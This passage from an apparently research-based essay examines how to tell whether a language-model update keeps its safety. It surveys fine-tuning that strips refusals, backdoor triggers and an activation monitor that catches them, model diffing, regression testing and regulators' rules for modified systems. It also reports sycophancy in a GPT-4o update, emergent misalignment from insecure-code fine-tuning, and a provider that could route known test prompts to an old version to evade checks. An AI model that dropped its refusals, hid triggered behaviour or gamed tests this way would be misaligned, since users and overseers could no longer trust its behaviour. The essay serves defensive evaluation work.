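|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

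Versions that scored better before the update did not reliably score better afterwards. The versions with 256 extra examples had perfect scores at first but were the worst of their family after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning method mattered more than the starting score. With 100 examples, LoRA adapters did far less damage than full fine-tuning, but models lost more of their protection when the adapters were trained on 5,000.

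The full fine-tuning lowered the standard Llama model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a careful developer would probably have rejected the update for that reason alone. But the standard Qwen model lost less than 5 points on the same test while its rate of unsafe answers rose to 63.6%. Choosing harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training reduced the damage to Llama in most cases, but the unsafe rate still exceeded 50%.

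The damage was easy to repair, though a developer would have to notice it first. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero in a model trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough in one trained on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also found that the damaged model still carried a signal for refusal in its activations, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Maintainability includes the effort of repair, so these models did well on that measure, even though harmless training had damaged their safety behaviour.

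Trial fine-tuning is also an imperfect test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up caused large differences in safety scores. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can appear to improve or reduce safety depending on the benchmark and the judge. A model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" may also lose the ability to write coherent replies, which makes standard safety tests hard to interpret. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing such damage, therefore uses several benchmarks.

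To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten customer updates would break the refusals, a developer would need 29 independently chosen trial updates without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing one fine-tuned copy with thousands more prompts would not reduce that number. The trials would also have to resemble the updates customers make.

### Training refusals to last

Some methods try to protect refusals during the update. Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first few tokens, which made refusals more persistent. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) similarly constrains the tokens most closely linked to safety. Peng and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, and the compliance rate stayed below 2% in both models they tested. These methods all need the cooperation of whoever performs the update.

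A developer that publishes its weights can't count on that cooperation, so other methods try to build in resistance beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes dangerous material from the model's original training data. The resulting models withstood a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Removing the material has an advantage over training a model to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that its safeguard kept the rate of harmful answers unchanged after harmful fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and dataset. The safeguard's threshold stayed fixed throughout, so the result doesn't cover changes to the threshold.

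Such results are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of harmless and hostile updates for testing defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences from a list of fifteen and found that protection eroded as training continued. A defence that survives a short test may only be delaying the damage, since whoever fine-tunes a published model decides how long to train it.

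A developer can more easily predict whether a behaviour will survive an update to its own model, because it chooses the data, the method and the length of training. It can also try the exact update on a copy before release, but that tests the updated model rather than predicting the result.

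## How can an unknown change between two versions be found?

A developer can test an updated model before release, but only for changes that somebody thought of. Software engineers rely less on guesswork. A version control system compares the old and new source code line by line and lists every difference. A dependency analysis then traces which parts of the program use the changed lines, and engineers rerun only the tests that reach those parts. For example, if a programmer changes the function that rounds overtime pay in a payroll program, and 40 of the program's 2,000 tests reach that function, the engineers rerun only those 40.

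Comparing versions is even easier for a neural network, because an assessor can simply subtract one set of weights from the other. But the dependency analysis fails, because full fine-tuning can change every weight, and nearly every weight can influence nearly every output through the layers after it. The update would therefore appear to affect the whole model, and the developer could not skip any checks.

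Researchers use model diffing to discover how two models differ without knowing in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to version control, since reviewing what changed should take less work than analysing each new model from scratch. Model diffing can compare the models' weights, activations or outputs.

### Where the weights changed most

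Looking at the parts of the model that changed most can fail to narrow the search. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) show why in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained two versions of a 64-layer model to write programs. They rewarded one version for passing tests on small inputs, while the other also had to pass tests on large inputs, which slow programs fail. As expected, the first version wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory.

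Each layer after the first two accounted for about 1.6% of the squared weight difference. In hybrid models built from the layers of both versions, swapping the first 16 or last 16 layers had almost no effect on how often programs ran out of time. The middle 32 layers accounted for the whole change in behaviour, and eight of those accounted for about half of it.

*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between the size of an update and its effect. Updates to randomly chosen adapter weights barely changed a model's predictions, even though they were about as large as other updates that did change them. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranked the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how much their changes since the base model contributed to refusals. Resetting 1% of the weights to their base-model values removed refusals while preserving the model's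 other abilities. But building this ranking required knowing in advance which behaviour to look for.

The size of weight changes sometimes helps locate what changed in a model. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that instruction training in three Llama models changed the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, more than the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. The MLP blocks also had the larger role in causal experiments. However, a group of weights can seem important just because it contains many weights. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two models specialised for medicine, and in one of them the MLP blocks held 87% of the weights under study and 88% of the squared change. In both models, the MLP part of the update reproduced more of the gain on medical questions than the other parts tested, but random selections of similar size could do about as well or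 better.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tried something closer to a dependency analysis. They estimated which components mattered for a task by masking key words in the input and calculating the effect on the answer. The layers that mattered most were often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. When two dissimilar tasks shared more of the important components, fine-tuning on one tended to harm the other more, and freezing the shared components prevented part of the damage. A developer could use this overlap to decide which tests to run first, but a correlation isn't enough reason to skip the rest.

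### Watching the main directions of change

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) combine static and dynamic assessment. They split each matrix of the weight difference into patterns ranked by singular value, as in the scans of LoRA adapters. They then take the output directions of the 20 strongest patterns in each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

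The rest of the method requires running the model. For each token, a monitor measures how closely the activations line up with each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It records the lowest and highest values for each direction in ordinary traffic and flags any conversation with a value outside that range. If the values for one direction have stayed between −0.12 and 0.15, a backdoor trigger that pushes the value to 0.40 would set off the alarm, even if nobody knew the trigger existed. The range then widens to include 0.40, so the operator has to act on the first alarm because the same value won't set off another.

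False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. The newest of n ordinary conversations has a 1/n chance of having the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts with triggers and wrongly flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. On five of the models, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while a leading black-box detector caught 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The monitor did less well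 on models trained to forget a subject, flagging 36% to 95% of replies to questions about that subject.

The same directions can help describe an update. The researchers ran a million conversations through each of three openly available models and had a language model summarise the ones with the most extreme values for each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. Such an audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in them.

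The method also assumes that the important changes are among the strongest directions. In the programming models of Zheng and colleagues, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 10–19% of the squared change in each layer. Watching the twenty strongest directions would therefore leave out most of such an update.

### A shared dictionary for two models

Subtracting weights works only if both versions have the same architecture, and new releases often don't. Crosscoders avoid this problem by comparing activations. Like a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder approximates activations as a sum of a few learned directions, but it uses the same strengths f for both models:

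activations of model A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

activations of model B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Each feature has a direction a in model A and a direction b in model B. The ratio |a|/(|a| + |b|), where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the directions, shows which model uses the feature more. Lengths of 3 and 3 give 0.5, so the models share the feature. Lengths of 3 and 0.1 give 0.97, so the feature belongs almost entirely to model A.

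A standard crosscoder tends to miss the features an assessor is looking for, those that only one model has, because training favours features that help reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model and fix their directions in the other model at zero. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this version found more of the 102 than two earlier designs did. It usually raised more false alarms too, but the researchers consider that worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false alarm.

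They then compared real models with different architectures, training the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations. When comparing Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Another comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

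These interventions are good evidence that the features affect behaviour. But somebody had to pick those features out of thousands of reserved ones, and nobody knows how many real differences the crosscoder missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they didn't test this. They also report that Anthropic used model diffing to track signs of test awareness during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

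When two versions have the same architecture, an assessor can also subtract one's activations from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to check whether such a difference matters. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the difference with the base model's, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They repeated this with randomly chosen differences for comparison.

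### Comparing the replies

All these methods need the weights of both models, but outside testers often have only the models' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only replies. Both start with the two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies. Software groups similar differences, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The other method feeds the replies to a separate reader model and applies a sparse autoencoder to the reader model's activations to find features that are more common in one version's replies.

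The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They measured how often the described behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis identified the right model. Both measures are necessary because a hypothesis can be accurate but rarely apply. When one version had learned to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice identified the right model every time, but the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of cases.

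Two methods, one using a language model and the other an autoencoder, both found that a September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, a change nobody had documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model reported that the preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

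This result supports using the simpler method when only replies are available, but it doesn't show that comparing replies works as well as reading the models' activations. The researchers also tested both methods on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both missed the assumption and instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter replies. The model never stated the assumption in its replies to the test prompts, and the researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

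Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a behaviour appears on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 1,000 such prompts has only about a 10% chance of showing it even once, and a single example would not form a group.

### Predicting which answers an update will spoil

An operator may also want to know which requests the new version will get wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict negative flips, cases the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. They studied five updates within model families, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights and six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They treated the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a separate case.

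On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new versions failed 25–29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The update from Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 raised accuracy on MATH, the harder mathematics benchmark, by 1.8 percentage points, but the new version failed 55% of the problems that the old version had solved.

The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, which is the probability it gives its chosen option or, for longer replies, the average log-probability of its tokens. Other signals compare the two versions' probabilities or activations. One of them, likelihood drift, is the average over the tokens of the new reply of

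log p_new(token) − log p_old(token)

The drift is high when the new version writes text that the old version would be unlikely to write. If the new version gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the old version gives each token 0.1, the drift is log 5, or about 1.6.

Among answers that were correct before the update, Sheng and Lu measured how well confidence alone predicted flips, then how much each of the other signals added. They measured prediction quality with AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the range across the five updates. Likelihood drift does not apply to the multiple-choice tests.

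| Benchmark | AUROC of the new model's confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift | Updates with a gain above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 to 0.85 | – | – |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.74 | – | – |
| GSM8K (easier mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | 1 of 5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | 3 of 5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | 3 of 5 |
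| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | 4 of 5 |

No signal was best for every task and update. Confidence was usually enough for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Measuring how much the two versions' answer probabilities differed worked better on multiple choice, but this almost restates the outcome, because if the old answer was right, any change of answer is a flip. Comparisons between versions helped more often with harder mathematics and programming, perhaps because a model can write a fluent program with high confidence and still get one line wrong. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The HumanEval results are especially imprecise because there were only 10 to 17 flips per update.

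Low confidence in the old model predicted negative flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, but poorly on HumanEval, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64. Negative flips therefore aren't simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

In practice, the operator also doesn't know whether the old answer was right. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. The AUROC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less, as for one update on HumanEval, where it went from 0.80 to 0.76.

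A further test sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Sending back a random 10% would catch about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using new model's confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0 |
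| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Falling back to the old model also loses answers that only the new model gets right, which is why catching 30.8% of the flips brought no gain on MBPP. The only clear gain is about three problems out of 164, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. An operator would have to keep the old model running and, for signals that compare the two models, run both on every request. None of the benchmarks measured refusals, so it is unclear whether any of these signals would predict a lost refusal.

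### Fixed regression suites and their blind spot

When developers can't reliably pick out the cases at risk, they can rerun a regression suite, a set of tests that stays the same across versions. The suite makes versions easy to compare and can reveal negative flips among its cases, but it misses changes that its tests don't cover. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update, for example, did not cover sycophancy. A suite also becomes less representative if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, because the model may then do better on those tests than on similar requests from users.

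*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes testing each update on both a fixed regression set and a fresh set with a different mix of requests. It also suggests measuring drift as the share of requests for which the two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 12 of 1,000 requests change from declined to answered, the drift is 1.2%, and somebody can read those 12 replies.

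This measure misses changes in an answer's content. If both versions answer a question about savings but the new one recommends a reckless investment, the measured drift is zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tested it on real updates.

When model diffing reveals an unwanted difference between two versions, the developer can add a test for it to the suite and run that test on every later version.

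### Noticing a change from outside

A customer who uses a model through an interface may not know that it has a new version to test. Single replies vary by chance, and small rounding differences between servers can change them even when the software always picks the most likely token. The customer therefore needs to compare many replies, as when counting negative flips.

The customer sends the same set of prompts many times, stores the replies, and repeats this later. Suppose one prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10, and the model picks 7 in 60 of 100 replies in March but only 40 of 100 in April. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the customer can mix the 200 replies, split them at random into two groups of 100, and compare the number of sevens in each group. If the customer does this thousands of times, fewer than 1% of the splits will show a difference of 20 or more,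 so something has probably changed.

This is called a permutation test, and it works equally well for other measures, such as reply length or the share of refusals. Small changes are easiest to detect on prompts where no next token is close to certain. A small change in the network's scores that raises a token's probability from 50% to 55% would raise a probability of 99% only to about 99.2%. If the interface reports token probabilities, the customer can see such changes without estimating them from hundreds of replies.

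Small changes in safety behaviour take much more data to detect. Suppose the refusal rate for a certain request falls from 95% to 94%. The customer would need more than 8,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise three or four a year even if nothing changed.

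The customer also has to spread the requests over time, because different servers may behave differently. When a routing fault at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, a batch of 100 requests would probably have included at most one affected request.

A test that detects a change doesn't show whether the provider changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software, or whether the change is harmful. A customer who has stored the old version's replies to a wide range of prompts can use the output comparison of Kempf and colleagues to look for what changed. The model may have changed even if the test finds no difference, because a new backdoor might not affect any of the test prompts, and a dishonest provider could recognise those prompts and keep sending them to the old version.

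## How much of the old version's evidence counts for the new one?

A developer who has run one version of a model a million times would rather not repeat those runs for the next. Updates are usually meant to be improvements, so it seems reasonable to carry the old reliability figure over. Other industries have formal rules for this. French law on railway safety requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, and in the United States a maker of medical devices can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence such reasoning justifies for software, and found that it depends heavily on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

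### The cost of a little doubt

Suppose an assessor knows that the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, and has confidence c, a probability between 0 and 1, that the new version's pfd is no higher. If the new version is no worse, its pfd is at most p. If it is worse, nothing the assessor knows limits how much worse, so its pfd could be as high as 1. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the highest possible expected pfd:

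c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, the bound is 0.00099 + 0.01, or about 0.011. This is about eleven times the old pfd, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. With 90% confidence, the bound is about 0.1. With complete certainty, it is still 0.001, because a version that is "no worse" may be exactly as bad as the old one.

The bound stays below twice the old pfd, p, only if the assessor's doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one is no larger than about p. If a chatbot gives out the poisonous gas recipe once in 100,000 requests, the developer would have to be 99.999% sure that the update had made it no worse.

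Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which is why they assume that a bad update fails every time. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible pfd, and revises it as test results come in. Few assessors can justify a whole prior, so in the conservative version assessors state only the beliefs that their evidence supports, then calculate the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. The result is often pessimistic, but it can be too optimistic only if one of the stated beliefs or the statistical model of the tests is wrong.

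### What clean tests of the new version add

A single successful run rules out a pfd of 1, so even a few tests lower the bound a lot. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' scenarios, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version's pfd is at most 0.001. The table shows the highest possible expected pfd of the new version after different numbers of failure-free tests.

| Clean tests of the new version | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
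|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.0210 | 0.0110 |
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.00171 | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

In the middle column, the assessor has 1% doubt about the old version and 1% about the improvement, so there is at most a 2% chance that the new version is bad. The worst case is a pfd of about 0.09, because a version that always fails could not have passed ten tests and one that rarely fails would do little harm. A version with that pfd passes ten tests 38% of the time, so passing them reduces the 2% chance to about 0.8%. This adds 0.008 × 0.09, or about 0.0007, to the 0.001 from the good case.

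No number of clean tests can bring the bound below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old pfd is probably at most 0.001, so in the worst case it is exactly 0.001 and the new version is no better. After 10,000 clean tests this bound is needlessly pessimistic, since the 3/n rule applied to those tests alone gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0003.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend that the assessor say more about how good the old version might be. If the assessor gives a 50% chance that the old version never fails, the middle column's bound after 10,000 tests falls to 0.000029. That belief would be hard to defend for a chatbot. An assessor with a long operating record can instead give a full probability distribution for the old pfd.

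Even then, the old evidence may not save any testing. In one example, the assessor had a full distribution for the old version's probability of failure on demand (pfd), with an average of about 0.001, and was 90% sure that the new version was no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the new version's expected pfd was 0.000114. A standard calculation that ignores the old version needs only 40,394 such tests to support the same figure with 99% confidence. When the assessor was certain that the new version was no worse, 100,000 tests supported a pfd of 0.000026, for which the standard calculation needs about 175,000.

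### Why the old distribution makes an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that when an assessor is certain the new version is no worse than the old one, using the old version's distribution of possible pfds as the prior for the new version is cautious only until testing begins. It stops being cautious once the assessor starts revising that prior with test results.

Suppose the old version's pfd is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, and the new version passes 1,000 tests. If the new version's pfd had to be one of the same two values, the tests would almost rule out 0.01, since a version with that pfd has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. The new version's expected pfd would be about 0.0001.

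But "no worse" allows for other values. If the old pfd was 0.01, the new one might be 0.001, which is ten times better but still bad. A partial improvement like this makes a bad version harder to catch by testing. A version with a pfd of 0.001 passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a version with a pfd of 0.0001. If the new version passes, there is still a 29% chance that its pfd is 0.001, and its expected pfd is about 0.00036, more than three times the first answer.

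The gap grows with the number of tests. For one of the smooth distributions that Littlewood and colleagues use, with an average of about 0.001, the shortcut gives an expected pfd of 0.0000089 after 100,000 clean tests, while the conservative method gives 0.000026.

Changing the claim can also change which prior is cautious. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst case for a different claim: that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. They point out that the worst-case prior depends on the claim, the observations and the statistical model. An assessor who switches from estimating an average failure rate to asking whether the next million requests will all succeed therefore has to work out the worst case again.

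### When the old evidence is a stress test

The same mathematics applies when a system's surroundings change but the system doesn't. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that conditions in the new rocket would be no harsher. An update to a chatbot can change both the system and its surroundings, because a more capable version may attract new users with different requests.

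*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the method to stress tests. The pfd is again the average of the failure rates for each type of demand, weighted by how common each type is.

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of plain demands and 1% of hard ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would fail on 0.55% of demands on average. If only 1% of demands in use are hard, it would fail on about 0.11% of them. Because the system is more reliable in use than in the test, a test with no failures is good evidence that it is reliable in ordinary use.

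This works under two conditions. Within each type, the test inputs must follow the same distribution as inputs in use. The types that the tester makes more common must also be the harder ones. Engineers can often meet the second condition for hardware with known physical limits. For software faults, they may know only that certain types of demand have tended to cause more failures in earlier systems. In that case, Salako and colleagues claim only that the *expected* pfd is no higher in use than in the test.

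Stress tests of chatbots can violate both conditions. A program that searches for attacks produces strings that no user would type, and safety training may make a model more careful with obvious attacks than with plain requests. If the model fails on 0.01% of attacks and 0.1% of plain requests, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 0.055%, about half the rate in ordinary use.

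### How a long clean record can backfire

More evidence about the old situation doesn't always help. In another of Salako and colleagues' examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in a second city. The company is 90% sure that the car meets its design goal of at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% sure that the second city is no harder. The company needs to show that the car is at least as safe in the second city as an average human driver, who has about one fatal event in 100 million miles.

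According to their formula, the company can be at least 89.5% confident of this before the car has driven anywhere. This minimum peaks at 94.1% after 460 million miles in the first city without a fatal event. By 7.55 billion miles it has dropped to 88.9%, and it keeps falling.

The cause is the remaining 5% of doubt, which leaves open the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. Each clean mile in the first city makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect there, which this combination also requires. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable. They answer that the company should then look for evidence against it and add that evidence to its stated beliefs.

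The equivalent mistake with a model update would be to keep collecting clean runs of the old version after the point where the developer would learn more by running the new one or finding better reasons to think it is no worse.

### What could justify high confidence

Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence that an update did no harm on how often similar changes have made things worse. If eight successes in eight projects give a development method a 90% chance of succeeding next time, the same rule requires 98 harmless comparable updates in a row for 99% confidence. Few developers have updated a large model that often, and OpenAI's run would have ended with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, since a fix is more likely to help than to harm. If the old version's pfd is 0.001, that gives a bound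 of about 0.5 on the new version's pfd before testing.

A developer can get further with evidence about the particular update.

| Ground for "no worse" | What the assessor does | Kind | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Compares the two files | Static | Prompts, settings or serving software may have changed |
| A proof that still holds | Applies a verifier to the new weights | Static | Covers one stated property and set of inputs |
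| A new filter that can only block replies | Checks how the parts connect | Static | Says nothing about useful replies it blocks |
| A small weight difference | Subtracts the weights | Static | Size is a poor guide to effect |
| An understood difference | Compares activations or replies | Dynamic | The comparison may miss something |
| A passed regression suite | Runs the new version on fixed tests | Dynamic | Misses changes outside the suite |

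Identical weights are the strongest ground for applying the old version's evidence to the new one, but only evidence about the network itself. The faults that affected Claude in 2025 made its answers worse even though the weights were the same. To claim that the whole system is no worse, the developer also has to compare the system prompt, the settings and the software on every kind of server.

A proof about the old weights doesn't automatically apply to the new ones, but the developer may be able to reuse it. Suppose a verifier has proved that the old network's output never exceeds 1.2, and the safety limit is 1.5. If it can also prove that the update changes the output by at most 0.2 for every permitted input, the new output never exceeds 1.4. This is realistic only for networks that verifiers can handle. A proof about ordinary code around the model, such as code that blocks unapproved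 payments, still holds after any change to the weights.

A similar argument applies to adding a filter. Salako and colleagues consider a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safety action. The new system can fail only in situations where the old one would have failed, so its pfd can't be higher, whatever the old pfd was. Likewise, adding a filter that can only block a chatbot's replies can't make harmful replies more likely, provided that the model behind it hasn't changed. Some doubt remains, because a new component can introduce a design fault. Littlewood and colleagues warn that replacing a component with one that better meets its specification can make the system less reliable if the specification is wrong.

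Most updates to language models change the weights, so only the last three rows of the table apply. Of these, the size of the weight difference is the one measure that doesn't require running the model, and it is the weakest evidence. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples has been enough to undo most of a model's refusals.

A regression suite gives more direct evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the suite's size. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers block an update unless it meets a threshold for each kind of risk. For a coding assistant, their example thresholds are a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct format in 100% of structured outputs and no security violations. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their trial by intuition and that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a suite covers enough. The trial ran each model at most 125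 times. Even if those runs had all been independent and none had failed, the true failure rate could still have been 2.4%.

A developer must also avoid counting the same runs twice. If passing a test suite is what makes the developer 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the runs in that suite can't also count among the clean tests that lower the bound.

The claim applies to one kind of failure and one distribution of requests, whatever the grounds for it. A new version may write better programs and refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before, but deceive its users more often. The developer then needs a separate value of c for each property, and the evidence for one value may be of little use in estimating the others.

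### What regulators require after a change

The strictest approach gives the old version's record no weight. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts experience from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do. Their objection is fair for conventional software but weaker for neural networks, where small amounts of training have had large effects.

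The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after every change. The assessment checks that the system meets the law's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical threshold. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

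The assessment involves both reviewing documents and running the system. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. An outside body carrying out the assessment can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties. Under the code, they have to update their safety report when something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable, for example when further training changes what the model can do. If they made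 the change deliberately, they have to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. They also have to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code also contains a version of the "no worse" argument. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks of the relevant dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference between the models that could increase risk. The benchmarks require running the model, while the differences considered can include those in architecture and safeguards. The code doesn't require a probability that the comparison is right, so a developer could comply without knowing whether c is 0.9 or 0.999.

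A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model may take on a developer's legal duties. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. This threshold is a poor measure of risk, though it may be a workable way to divide legal responsibility. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it broadly misaligned, and would have used a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold.

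The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. The performance thresholds are set in the plan and vary by device. Makers check them mostly by running the updated device on test data.

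This approach suits models whose makers can say in advance what will change, such as a scan reader retrained every year on more images of the same kind. It is harder to apply when a hospital's software relies on a chatbot that another company updates. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that such an update can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change in the product's own code. If the change in behaviour is large enough, the product's maker may have to reassess it or even notify the regulator.

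### What developers require of themselves

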